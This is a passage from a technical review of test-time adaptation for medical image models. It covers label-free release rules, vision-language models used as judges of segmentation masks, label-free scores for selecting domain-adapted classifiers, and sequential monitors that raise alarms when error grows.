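| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 0.723 | 0.539 | 0.324 | Unadapted |
| Brain tumor, new MRI sequence | 0.449 | 0.404 | 0.131 | Unadapted |
| Whole heart, change of contrast | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.000 | Unadapted |
| Retinal images, trained on full views | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | Unadapted |
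| Retinal images, trained on cropped views | 0.383 | 0.520 | 0.707 | Recalibrated |
| Heart MRI, new vendor | 0.773 | 0.549 | 0.746 | Unadapted |
| Heart MRI, stronger magnet | 0.842 | 0.822 | 0.835 | Unadapted |
| Mean | 0.483 | 0.439 | 0.457 | 0.502 |

Recalibration harmed six models, and four of those lost more than 0.15. Three others improved and one stayed at zero. The largest losses came where the unadapted model already worked fairly well, and the largest gains came where it worked badly, which fits the earlier pattern in photographs.

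How Gu and colleagues chose images may have made recalibration look worse. They adapted on a pool of twenty images per site, using the expert masks to ensure that each contained the organ or lesion. If the training data also included slices without it, the pool had proportionally more foreground than the training data, and this difference in content can make recalibration harmful. A hospital without labels could not select images this way.

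Gu and colleagues then compared the full rule with simpler ones that chose from the same models.

| Selection rule | Models replaced, of 10 | Harmful replacements | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the unadapted model | 0 | 0 | 0.483 |
| Lowest entropy | 9 | 5 | 0.460 |
| Score q alone | 8 | 4 | 0.460 |
| Visual comparison alone | 3 | 1 | 0.496 |
| Full rule | 2 | 0 | 0.502 |

Choosing by entropy did worse than never adapting, as it had for Tent on photographs. Adding foreground fraction and component count barely helped, because half the replacements were still harmful. The visual comparison made the largest difference, mainly by rejecting most updates that q would have accepted.

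The full rule correctly decided whether to update the model on eight of the ten transfers. On six, none of the four candidates improved the model, and the rule left it unchanged. On the other four, at least one candidate did improve the model. The rule improved it on two of these and wrongly left it unchanged on the other two.

The rule achieved only about a quarter of the available gain. Choosing the best model for every transfer would have given a mean Dice of 0.558. On the cropped retinal images, the rule released the recalibrated model, which had a Dice of 0.520, although Tent would have given 0.707.

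The worst refusal was on the liver transfer, where recalibration would have raised Dice from 0.089 to 0.385. Even the higher score is too low for clinical use, so a hospital might have lost little in practice. But this case shows that the rule can reject a large improvement, presumably because the measurements or the visual comparison did not reflect it.

### The same method on two 3D networks

Gu and colleagues also recalibrated two 3D U-Nets, each with 17 batch-normalization layers. Dice fell by 0.373 on one dataset and rose by 0.084 on the other. Tent lowered Dice by 0.114 on the first dataset and raised it by 0.215 on the second.

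Inspecting the networks would not have predicted this, because the two U-Nets had the same kind and number of layers. Inspection can show that recalibration will do nothing, as with two other 3D networks that had no batch normalization. The study does not apply the release rule to the two U-Net updates, so it is unknown whether the rule would have stopped the loss of 0.373.

### Can a vision-language model tell which mask is better?

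The rule depends heavily on GPT-5.2's preferences, and Gu and colleagues do not measure how often those preferences match Dice on individual images. The closest evidence comes from *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In that study, AI agents wrote segmentation programs, then looked at each resulting mask drawn over the scan, edited it if they saw a problem, and rated every version from 0 to 100.

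The agents changed the mask in 2,107 cases. They rated the revision higher in 91% of these, but Dice rose in only 50%. In one case, an agent raised its rating from 45 to 65 while Dice fell from 0.85 to 0.46. Within a case, the ratings matched the direction of change 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 69.6% for Claude models and 55.4% for GPT models, which were newer than the GPT-5.2 in MedAdaptAgent.

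Looking at the masks still helped somewhat. Across all the masks in the study, about twice as many improved as got worse, mostly because the agents noticed and removed large areas outside the organ. A visual judge may therefore catch a badly failed update but miss a boundary that has moved by a few pixels.

The table uses these accuracies to estimate roughly how often an update that makes every mask worse would still win at least four of the six votes in a six-image test, which was enough to pass in the worked example. The estimate assumes that the judge's errors are independent from image to image.

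| Judge's accuracy per image | Update that harms every image | Update that helps every image |
|---|---|---|
| 55.4% | 25% | 45% |
| 66.7% | 10% | 68% |

More images would improve both columns, as long as the judge doesn't make the same mistake on all of them. If the judge prefers smooth outlines, for example, and recalibration smooths every mask, more images would only make the wrong vote more decisive.

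GPT-5.2 may do better than these figures suggest because it compares two masks and produced neither of them. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested four leading vision-language models on more than 4,000 outputs with deliberate errors. The outputs were either written answers about images or generated images, not medical masks. When the models scored one output at a time, they missed 25–48% of the errors in answers and 32–56% of those in images, depending on the model and the prompt. When they compared the faulty output with the original, they missed 12–23% and 18–36%.

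In direct comparisons, the models usually picked a winner even when both outputs were equally good, so a clear preference for the recalibrated masks might reflect a harmless difference in appearance. Khan and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order reversed, because such models can favor whichever output comes first. A hospital using a visual judge should do the same.

Judging a single mask is a different task, and the results are moderate. *Beyond Pixel Agreement* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had general models accept or reject masks of organs and tumors, using a prompt that led them through the anatomy step by step. On 96 test images, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with clinical experts on 78% and GPT-4o on 70%. Always giving the more common answer would have matched the experts on about 60%. Both models are now old, but the task was also easier in one respect, because it did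 not require telling two similar masks apart.

### Training the judge

A vision-language model can contain useful information that its answers do not reflect. *Supervision-Aware Evaluation of MedGemma for Reference-Assisted Radiotherapy Contour Ranking* (Moon, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model, could tell if a contour differed severely from an expert's when shown both. Its yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal features reached 0.78 on the same 12 patients.

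The errors in that test were artificial shifts, shrinkages and enlargements. A classifier that used basic measurements of the contours reached 0.75, so the vision-language model added little. Still, a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers should not assume that the model can identify the better mask.

*Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge* trains the whole judge on four million pairs of CT slices and masks. The judge's predictions correlated with true Dice at 0.902 on held-out scans. On a separate CT collection, the correlation was 0.850 for masks the researchers had shrunk and 0.775 for masks they had enlarged.

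Those correlations are high, but they pool masks from many patients. Cao and colleagues let their agents train estimators of Dice on labeled masks. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.88 with true Dice across all validation masks, but only 0.25 among revisions of the same case. The estimators could detect artificially damaged masks but not the smaller differences between real attempts. Using them to guide revisions closed none of the typical gap between revising without a score and revising with true Dice.

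The circularity objection applies to visual judges too. In *AutoMiSeg*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to score whether the region inside a mask looked like the named organ or lesion, then searched for the image adjustments and prompts that scored highest. When they searched separately for each colonoscopy image instead of once for a batch, the judge's score rose but true Dice fell. MedAdaptAgent does much less of this kind of optimization because it chooses from only four label-free candidates.

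### Zero harmful updates out of two

The full rule's harm among accepted was zero, but it accepted only two updates. If the true share of harmful updates among those it accepts is h, the chance that two are both harmless is (1 − h)². That chance is at least 5% for h up to about 78%, so the result is compatible with any true harm rate up to that level (a one-sided 95% bound). Even if half of accepted updates were harmful, as with q alone, both would be harmless a quarter of the time.

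The rejected candidates add some evidence. The four methods produced 40 candidates on the ten transfers, and the rule released none of the 26 that were harmful. But releasing one random candidate for each of two random transfers would also have avoided harm about 10% of the time.

The comparison with the visual judge alone is even weaker evidence. The results differ by a single update (one harmful replacement out of three versus none out of two), so the study cannot establish that entropy and the mask measurements add anything to the visual comparison.

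Gu and colleagues set the weights and thresholds by hand, and they say that using them to limit the risk of harm would require independent calibration. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.029 instead of 0.03 would have let the update pass on an even vote. The expected foreground fraction depends on how a site crops its images, so a value taken from the original hospital could penalize good masks at the new one.

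### The rule for classifiers

Without labels, the rule checks only that a classifier's predictions have not collapsed into one class and that a confidence-based quality score has risen by at least 0.03. A classifier's output has no shape to measure or overlay to compare.

This version harmed four of 13 transfers, and the largest loss in AUROC was 0.082. Mean AUROC was 0.809, compared with 0.810 for the unadapted models. The rule could have replaced at most 13 models, so at least 31% of its replacements were harmful.

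The release rule was still safer than recalibrating everything. On the 11 transfers where recalibration was possible, recalibrating every time harmed six and lowered mean AUROC from 0.802 to 0.787, and the largest loss was 0.124. But never adapting the classifiers would have worked as well on average as following the rule, without harming any of them.

### What a few labels add

When labels are available, MedAdaptAgent compares the two models' scores on the same cases. It repeatedly resamples the differences and normally releases the adapted model only if the average gain is at least 0.005 and the 10th percentile of the resampled averages is above zero.

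Five labeled images were enough for the system to correct its mistake on the liver transfer and accept the recalibrated model. Over all ten segmentation transfers, mean Dice rose to 0.694 with five labels and 0.774 with twenty, with no harmful replacements in either case. With one label, mean Dice was 0.516, and the one harmful replacement lowered Dice by only 0.001.

Most of that improvement came from training on the labels rather than from better decisions. When Gu and colleagues gave the system twenty labels but did not let it train on them, mean Dice was 0.527, only 0.025 above the result without labels.

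Labels did not prevent harmful decisions for classifiers either. With 12 labeled images for most tasks, mean AUROC rose to 0.837, but the system still harmed three of 13 transfers, compared with four without labels. Across four random draws of the labeled images, it made nine harmful replacements in 52 decisions, compared with 13 when Gu and colleagues chose the model with the highest AUROC on those images. In one draw, an adapted model did better than the unadapted one on the 12 labeled chest X-rays, but its AUROC on the test set was 0.617, compared with 0.788 for the unadapted model.

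## Thirteen label-free scores ranking 80,000 adapted classifiers

MedAdaptAgent's rule for classifiers relied on confidence and did no better than leaving the models unchanged. Researchers in a neighboring field, unsupervised domain adaptation, have proposed many other scores for choosing a classifier without labels. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on medical images.

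Each algorithm in the study trained a network on labeled scans from the original site and unlabeled scans from the new site together, for 10,000 or 30,000 steps. A hospital that has only the delivered model could not do this. Recalibration changes a finished network using only new scans. The study therefore provides little evidence about recalibration itself, but it does test the scores, which are used for much the same task in both settings.

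### Eleven transfers and ten algorithms

Five of the transfers use brain MRI to recognize Alzheimer's disease, four use chest X-rays to recognize pneumonia, and two use retinal images to recognize glaucoma. The brain and chest datasets come from different hospitals, scanners or patients. The retinal transfers are between images of the same people taken with two techniques, SLO and OCT.

All ten algorithms minimize a classification loss on the original scans plus λ times an adaptation loss that differs between algorithms. MMD, for example, reduces the distance between the two sites' features, while DANN and CDAN train the network to increase the errors of a second network trained to tell the sites apart. Xiong and colleagues ran each algorithm with three values of λ and saved 50 copies of the model per run. They used nine algorithms on each brain or chest transfer, so each score ranked 1,350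 candidates per transfer.

They compared each score's choice with that of an "oracle", which uses the new site's labels to pick the most accurate candidate. No real site has an oracle, but much published work relies on one. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) checked the official code of 35 papers and found that 30 used the full set of target labels to select their models.

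### Scores that use labels from the original site

Source risk is the model's average loss on held-out scans from the original site. Choosing a model by this score means assuming that the one that does best at the original site will also do best at the new site.

Importance-weighted validation gives more weight to the original scans that resemble the new ones. Suppose 80% of the original scans are of type A and 20% of type B, while the new site has 40% and 60%. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for B. If a model misclassifies 5% of A and 30% of B, its error on the original scans is 10%. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 30% = 20%, which is the true error at the new site.

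The calculation works if the same image would have the same diagnosis at both sites and if every type of scan at the new site also occurs at the original one. A new scanner can easily produce scans with no counterpart in the original data, and no weighting can correct for them.

You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore compare the network's internal features, which adaptation has already brought closer together. Their score, DEV, trains a small classifier to tell original scans from new ones. With equal numbers of each, an original scan that looks 75% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The weights W should average 1. If by chance they do not, DEV corrects the mean of the weighted losses L:

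DEV = mean(L) − [Cov(L, W) / Var(W)] · (mean(W) − 1)

This correction can become very large when the weights barely vary. In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) proposed a variant called DEV-N, which divides the weights by the largest one and then shifts them to average exactly 1, making the correction zero. All the weights lie between 0 and 2, so DEV-N tends to stay close to source risk.

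### Scores that use only the new scans

Mean entropy, where lower is better, can favor a collapsed model. Information maximization (InfoMax) guards against this by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. A high value means the model is confident about each patient but uses both diagnoses.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix, which has one row per scan and one column per class. It is largest when the predictions are confident and spread over the classes.

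Neighborhood density, from Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, measures how tightly the scans cluster:

1. Take the predicted probabilities for each scan as a vector and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute the dot product of each scan's vector with every other scan's.
3. Divide these similarities by 0.05 and apply a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that favor the closest neighbors.
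4. Compute the entropy of these probabilities, and average it over all scans.

A higher score is better, because a scan with many equally close neighbors has high entropy. The table applies the four scores to three invented models on 100 scans. Two models assign 90% confidence to every answer, and the third has collapsed and labels every scan diseased with 99% confidence.

| Score | Better | 50 diseased, 50 healthy | 14 diseased, 86 healthy | All diseased |
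|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Lower | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| InfoMax | Higher | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Nuclear norm | Higher | 12.7 | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| Neighborhood density | Higher | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Entropy and neighborhood density both give the collapsed model a good score. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest checking that the model still does well on the original training scans. InfoMax and the nuclear norm give the collapsed model a poor score, but they reward predicting equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, even at a site where only 14% are ill, which is roughly the share with Alzheimer's in AIBL, one of the brain datasets.

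Two of the other five scores are relevant below. ClassAMI groups the scans by their features and measures how well the groups match the predicted diagnoses. The MCC score measures how much the model's probabilities mix up the classes. One of the ten algorithms, also called MCC, trains models to minimize the same quantity.

### How often the chosen model was worse than the unadapted one

A hospital wants to know whether the chosen model beats the one it already has. Xiong and colleagues report the accuracy of every choice but do not count the harmful ones, so the figures below are calculated from their full results. The unadapted model is a network trained only on the original scans. Source risk selects its saved copy, as a vendor without labels from the new site might do. Its mean accuracy over the eleven transfers is 73.8%. (All accuracies here are balanced, so 50% is chance.)

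| Score | Needs original labels | Mean accuracy of its choices | Worse than unadapted, of 11 | Largest loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEV-N | Yes | 74.2% | 5 | 13.9 |
| Source risk | Yes | 73.3% | 6 | 13.9 |
| DEV | Yes | 73.2% | 5 | 12.5 |
| ClassAMI | No | 73.2% | 6 | 11.9 |
| MCC | No | 71.8% | 9 | 12.4 |
| Corr-C | No | 71.6% | 7 | 14.1 |
| InfoMax | No | 71.5% | 6 | 12.6 |
| TransScore | No | 70.4% | 8 | 20.2 |
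| Neighborhood density | No | 69.9% | 9 | 16.3 |
| Importance weighting | Yes | 69.4% | 7 | 17.9 |
| Nuclear norm | No | 67.4% | 6 | 27.8 |
| MixVal | No | 62.4% | 10 | 29.8 |
| Entropy | No | 54.1% | 10 | 32.3 |

Of the 143 choices, 94 (66%) were worse than the unadapted model. Only DEV-N, which needs labeled scans from the original site, beat that model on average, by 0.4 points. None of the nine scores that a hospital could compute without those labels did as well as the unadapted model.

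Some of these losses may be noise. Each accuracy is an average over three random seeds or five splits of the data, and 17 of the 94 losses were smaller than one point. But 55 were larger than five points.

The count also depends on the baseline. If the oracle also selects the unadapted model's saved copy, the baseline's mean accuracy rises to 79.9%, and 134 of the 143 choices fall below it. That comparison is too harsh for a site without labels.

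The scores ranked only adapted models, so the 66% is the harm rate among accepted models for a site that always replaces its model. Xiong and colleagues do not test whether a score would have ranked the unadapted model above its harmful replacement.

In the 2022 study, Musgrave and colleagues trained a million candidate models and recommended pairing the MCC algorithm with ClassAMI. That pair beat the unadapted model on 30 of 31 transfers between sets of photographs. On the medical transfers, however, it averages 74.0%, almost the same as not adapting, and does harm on five of the eleven.

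### The gap to the best available model

The oracle's choices averaged 84.5%, so good adapted models existed. If a site knew which of the 13 scores worked best for each transfer, its choices would average 78.2%. Xiong and colleagues call this difference the selection gap, which averages 6.4 points and reaches 10.6 on one chest X-ray transfer. With three other network designs, the gap on that transfer was still 6.1 to 8.3 points.

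Even 78.2% can't be achieved in practice, because finding the best score for each transfer requires labels. Using DEV-N for every transfer leaves the gap at about ten points.

However, the oracle's figure is probably too high, because it is the best score among more than a thousand candidates, measured on the same scans used to choose the best one. With so many candidates, some will score well by luck. The brain MRI test sets had only about 100 scans each, and in ADNI-3 only about 17 of them showed Alzheimer's, so classifying one of those 17 differently changes balanced accuracy by about three points. Luck cannot explain the whole gap, though, because the gap still averages 5.6 points on the chest and retinal transfers, most of which had far more images.

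Adaptation accounts for less than half of the oracle's advantage over the unadapted model. Using labels just to pick the best saved copy of the unadapted network raises accuracy from 73.8% to 79.9%. Adding the adapted candidates raises it by another 4.6 points.

### Why a score that works for one algorithm fails for another

Xiong and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each score and true accuracy. On the transfer from OCT to SLO, the nuclear norm's correlation was 0.88 for models from one algorithm, DALN, but −0.42 for those from another, ATDOC, where it tended to rank more accurate models lower. These figures come from a single random seed, but the averages over three seeds are similar, at 0.78 and −0.37.

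Mixing the algorithms made the rankings worse. On the transfer from ADNI-1 to ADNI-2, source risk had a correlation of 0.57 within one algorithm and −0.04 across all of them. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because Xiong and colleagues calculated the pooled figure from only the ten models per algorithm that the score ranked highest, and removing models with poor scores tends to lower a correlation by itself.

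A good correlation also doesn't guarantee a good choice, because a site deploys only the top-ranked model. On that same transfer, lower entropy was associated with higher accuracy within every algorithm, with average correlations from 0.33 to 0.72. But when the whole pool was ranked by entropy, the top model had an accuracy of exactly 50% in all five splits, which is the accuracy a collapsed model would have.

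The circularity objection explains some of the failures. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, a companion paper (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a score may favor algorithms whose training objective resembles it. The full results support this for the MCC score. On the transfer from OCT to SLO, selecting by this score from the whole pool gives the same mean and spread as selecting only among MCC-trained models, so the selected models were almost certainly MCC-trained. Their accuracy was 54.0%, whereas using the same score to select only among DANN-trained models would have given 66.3%.

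A site could avoid this by settling on one algorithm in advance. When InfoMax is used to select only among CDAN's models or only among DANN's, two of the eleven selected models are worse than the unadapted model, and mean accuracy is about 76%. With ATDOC, eight are worse. But the site would need labels to learn which algorithm suits which score, and the good pairs here are known only from the results.

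### Averaging the choices of many scores

Since no single score was reliable, Xiong and colleagues used each score to pick one model from each algorithm, then averaged their predictions. The table compares this ensemble with the alternatives. "Most labels" means choosing the candidate that does best on 25 labeled scans for brain MRI, or on 5% of the images elsewhere.

| Transfer | Unadapted | Best score | Ensemble | Most labels | Oracle |
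|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI-1 to ADNI-2 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| ADNI-1 to ADNI-3 | 82.8 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 83.3 | 94.2 |
| ADNI-2 to ADNI-1 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 89.2 |
| ADNI-2 to ADNI-3 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 92.0 |
| ADNI-1 and 2 to AIBL | 88.4 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 86.0 | 93.8 |
| RSNA to Child CXR | 74.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| Child CXR to RSNA | 72.4 | 75.4 | 74.4 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
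| LDD to CRD | 66.8 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| CRD to LDD | 68.6 | 74.9 | 55.1 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| SLO to OCT | 57.9 | 60.1 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| OCT to SLO | 59.5 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Mean | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

The ensemble is the most encouraging result in the study. It used no labels from the new site and did worse than the unadapted model on only one of the eleven transfers, CRD to LDD, but there it was 13.5 points worse. Most of the models chosen for that transfer were poor, so averaging them made a poor ensemble. The hospital might not have been able to detect this from the predictions.

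An ensemble also has to run many networks on every scan. The companion paper avoids this by using the averaged predictions only as stand-in labels. It selects the single candidate that agrees with them most often, giving both classes equal weight. Over seven transfers, this method averaged 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single score and 90.8% for the oracle.

The 13 scores contributed little to that result. When Xiong and colleagues averaged the predictions of every candidate without using any score, and again picked the candidate that agreed most with the average, accuracy was still 83.0%. The seven transfers also leave out CRD to LDD, where the ensemble had failed and a method that follows the majority would probably have failed too.

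A hospital with one delivered network cannot copy this approach directly. It could recalibrate the network on different batches of scans, but the versions would share nearly all their weights and probably most of their mistakes.

### What a few labels add

With the largest labeling budget, accuracy averaged 79.5%, higher than with the ensemble or with the best score on each transfer. The chosen model was worse than the unadapted one only on AIBL.

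Choosing a model with very few labels was risky. With the smallest label budget (five scans for brain MRI and 1% of the images elsewhere), the mean was 74.8%, and the chosen model was worse than the unadapted one on all five brain transfers. Five scans are too few to distinguish between more than a thousand candidates. Comparing two models is easier, but it still takes a reasonable number of labels.

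Labeling even a small percentage of the images can also take a lot of work, since 1% of RSNA is more than 260 X-rays. Xiong and colleagues took the labeled images from the same set they used to measure final accuracy. If they did not remove those images first, they had already used up to a quarter of the brain scans in the test to choose the winner, which would make these results look better than they are.

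Choosing the images carefully may reduce the number of labels needed. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) present CODA, a method that uses the candidate models' majority answers to make initial estimates of how often each model confuses one class with another. CODA then selects the image whose label should give the most information about which model is best. An expert labels that image, CODA updates its estimates, and the process repeats. On more than half of 26 image and text tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels.

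CODA targets overall accuracy, which can be misleading when few patients are ill. Balanced accuracy, the only measure Xiong and colleagues used, doesn't show whether a model's errors are missed cases or false alarms. A model that detects 95% of diseased patients and clears 65% of healthy ones scores 80%, and so does a model with those figures reversed. An update could therefore miss many more cases of pneumonia without counting as harmful. All eleven tasks were yes-or-no diagnoses, so it is unknown how well these scores would work with several diseases or with segmentation masks.

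## Raising an alarm while the model keeps adapting

Each of the 13 scores is used to pick one model at one moment, but under continual adaptation the model keeps changing. A monitor tracks the model along the stream and raises an alarm when its error seems to have grown too large. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that needs no labels from the new site. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided that an assumption about the model's uncertainty holds. AETTA's reset rule is also applied to a running model, but it has no such limit.

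### Why repeated checks need wider limits

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data. If a hospital tests each week's scans separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Pooling all the scans so far makes this chance grow more slowly, but it still grows. *SLOACI* (2025), a paper on online experiments, calls such repeated checking "peeking". Fixing the sample size in advance would avoid the problem, but Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* that nobody knows beforehand how much data it will take to detect a given change.

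A confidence sequence gives a new limit after every batch, and all the limits hold at once with a chosen probability, however long the stream runs. The hospital can therefore check as often as it likes and stop at any time. But each limit is looser than the one an ordinary confidence interval would give from the same data.

Schirmer and colleagues start from a 2022 monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses a label for every prediction. It computes two limits:

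- a lower limit on the running error, which is the average error over all batches so far (each batch counts with the model that was in use at the time);
- an upper limit on the source error, which is the unadapted model's error on data from the original site.

The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues set the tolerance at five percentage points for classification error and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole stream.

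### A lower bound on error without labels

To do without labels, the monitor flags each prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Uncertainty here is 1 minus the highest class probability. Every wrong prediction is either flagged or not, so

error = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong

The hospital can compute only the share flagged. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, on average over the stream so far,

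share flagged but right ≤ the same share at the source + share unflagged but wrong

Substituting this into the line above gives

error ≥ share flagged on the stream − share flagged but right at the source

The last term comes from labeled source data. If the monitor flags 40% of the stream, and 10% of all source images were flagged even though the model got them right, the error is at least 30%. Both columns below are consistent with the 40% and 10% figures.

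| Share of the stream | Assumption holds | Assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 28% | 11% |
| Flagged but right | 12% | 29% |
| Unflagged but wrong | 5% | 5% |
| True error | 33% | 16% |
| Label-free bound | 30% | 30% |

Suppose the source error is 12%, and the correction for having only 1,000 labeled source images adds 4 points. With the five-point tolerance, the alarm threshold is 0.21. The monitor subtracts a second correction from the 0.30, which is large at first and shrinks as images arrive. The alarm sounds once this second correction drops below 0.09. The alarm is correct in the first column but false in the second, where the true error of 16% is still within the 17% that the tolerance allows.

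For classification error, the assumption is the bound rearranged, so it holds exactly when the bound does not exceed the true error. The limit on false alarms is therefore guaranteed only under a condition that a hospital cannot check, because checking it requires a labeled stream, as Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge.

### From classification error to Dice

All their tests used classifiers, but the bound also covers losses that vary between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus Dice. The flag must then pick out scans whose loss exceeds some level τ, and the lower bound on the mean loss is τ times the earlier difference. If τ is 0.3 (a Dice below 0.7), the same 40% and 10% give a lower bound of only 0.09, and even a well-performing model could have a mean loss that high.

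Schirmer and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the share of cases with a high loss instead of the mean. In this example, the warning would be that at least 30% of the masks have a Dice below 0.7, which is more useful. The hospital would need a per-scan uncertainty score that separates bad masks from good ones, such as pairwise Dice among several networks. This use of the monitor is untested.

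### Choosing the threshold again after every update

Tent makes a model more confident, so with a fixed threshold the monitor would flag fewer and fewer predictions, whether or not they were right. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run every new version of the model on the 1,000 labeled source images and choose the threshold that best separates its wrong answers from its right ones. Using 100 images instead of 1,000 delayed detection slightly under a gradual change and otherwise made little difference.

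This step may not work for recalibration. In the earlier liver example, recalibration set the channel's mean to 180 and its standard deviation to 30, which suited the new scanner. Liver has the value 130 on scans from the original scanner, which now becomes −1.67, so the network misses it. A threshold chosen from those errors could be far too low for the new site, and the monitor would flag too much. Computing fresh statistics for every batch, including batches of source scans, would avoid the mismatch. Schirmer and colleagues did not test recalibration alone.

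### Four streams and an induced collapse

The main tests used the adaptation methods Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. SHOT adapts the normalization layers partly by training on the model's own predicted labels. The table shows the four streams. The results were the same for every method.

| Stream | Change from the training data | Error above the threshold? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | None | No | None |
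| ImageNet-C photographs | Heavy random noise | Yes | Within 25 batches |
| Yearbook portraits | Trained on 1930–1969, tested on 1970–2013 | Yes | Soon after the start |
| Satellite images | Trained on 2002–2014, tested on 2015–2017 | No, but rising | None |

Twenty-five batches of noisy photographs contain 800 images, which a hospital making 30 scans a day would need almost four weeks to collect. Still, the limit computed without labels stayed close to the one computed with them. A simpler monitor that treated average uncertainty as the error missed the rise in error on Yearbook for every method and raised a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary photographs.

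The assumption held at most points in these streams. It failed slightly at the start of the satellite stream, when the correction is largest and gives some protection. It failed throughout for the unadapted model on heavy noise. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, which doesn't change if the model isn't adapted.

They also made a model collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy photographs. The alarm sounded shortly after the collapse, even with a tolerance of 20 points. This is surprising for a signal based on confidence, and it probably happened because the threshold is chosen repeatedly. A model that gives the same answer for all 1,000 classes is wrong on nearly all the labeled source images too, so the best threshold flags almost everything.

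Collapse could be harder to catch in medical screening. If 8% of patients are ill and the model classifies everyone as healthy, it misses every ill patient, but its error is only 8%. If the source error is 5% and the monitor tolerates an increase of five points, it would not raise an alarm even with perfect labels.

### When uncertainty cannot separate right from wrong

The alarm failed for T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the final layer. Both keep one prototype (a typical set of features) per class and rescale the prototypes at each step. According to Schirmer and colleagues, this leaves all images with similar uncertainty at the start, so no threshold separates errors well from correct predictions. The bound fell far below the true error, and the monitor raised no alarm under heavy noise.

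They fixed this by replacing uncertainty with the distance between an image's features and the nearest prototype, which gave a much tighter bound for both methods. But they could see the failure only because they had labels. A hospital using a new adaptation method without labels would not know whether the lack of an alarm meant that the error was low or that the signal was unsuitable.

### Predicting errors with a second model

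The label-free bound extends work by Amoukou and colleagues on models that do not adapt. They train a second model on labeled data to predict how wrong the main model will be on each input. They choose a cut-off that picks out the cases with large errors while keeping false positives below 20%, and track the share of inputs in the stream whose predicted error is above it. The second model can be fairly inaccurate, because it only has to rank most large errors above most small ones.

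In their largest test on natural changes, Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income from US census data in one state and applied them to other states and years. The alarm caught 48% of the harmful changes, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead caught 1% of them. An alarm is therefore good evidence of harm, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that no harm occurred.

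It also makes a stricter assumption, that the share of cases flagged but correct is no higher than at the source, with no allowance for unflagged errors. This assumption held in only about half of the experiments, although the violations were often smaller than one percentage point.

Schirmer and colleagues applied this bound to adapting models. It missed the heavy noise in three of five cases and raised a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary photographs. But they used uncertainty in place of the trained second model, so this was not a full test of the original method.

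### Betting against unchanged entropy

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, by Bar, Shaer and Romano, tests whether the entropy of predictions has changed. It works like a series of bets:

1. Find where each new image's entropy ranks among the source entropies, as a number u from 0 to 1.
2. Start with one unit of play money, and before each image choose a stake s between −2 and 2 from the earlier results.
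3. Multiply the money by 1 + s · (u − 0.5).

If nothing has changed, u averages 0.5 and no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that money starting at 1 unit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the new images rank at 0.7 and the stake is 1, the money grows by a factor of 1.2 per image and passes 20 units after 17 images.

The test is fast and sensitive. It detected even the mildest change in brightness, though such changes barely affect accuracy. It also reacts when entropy rises or falls, so an update that corrects overconfidence can set it off as easily as one that ruins accuracy. Bar and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of classes may also trigger needless adaptation.

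Their method then uses the bets to adapt the model until its entropies match those from the source data. As the entropies get closer, the money from the bets stops growing. If the test raises no alarm after adaptation, this shows that the entropies match again, but it isn't independent evidence that the predictions are right.

### Changes that come late or slowly

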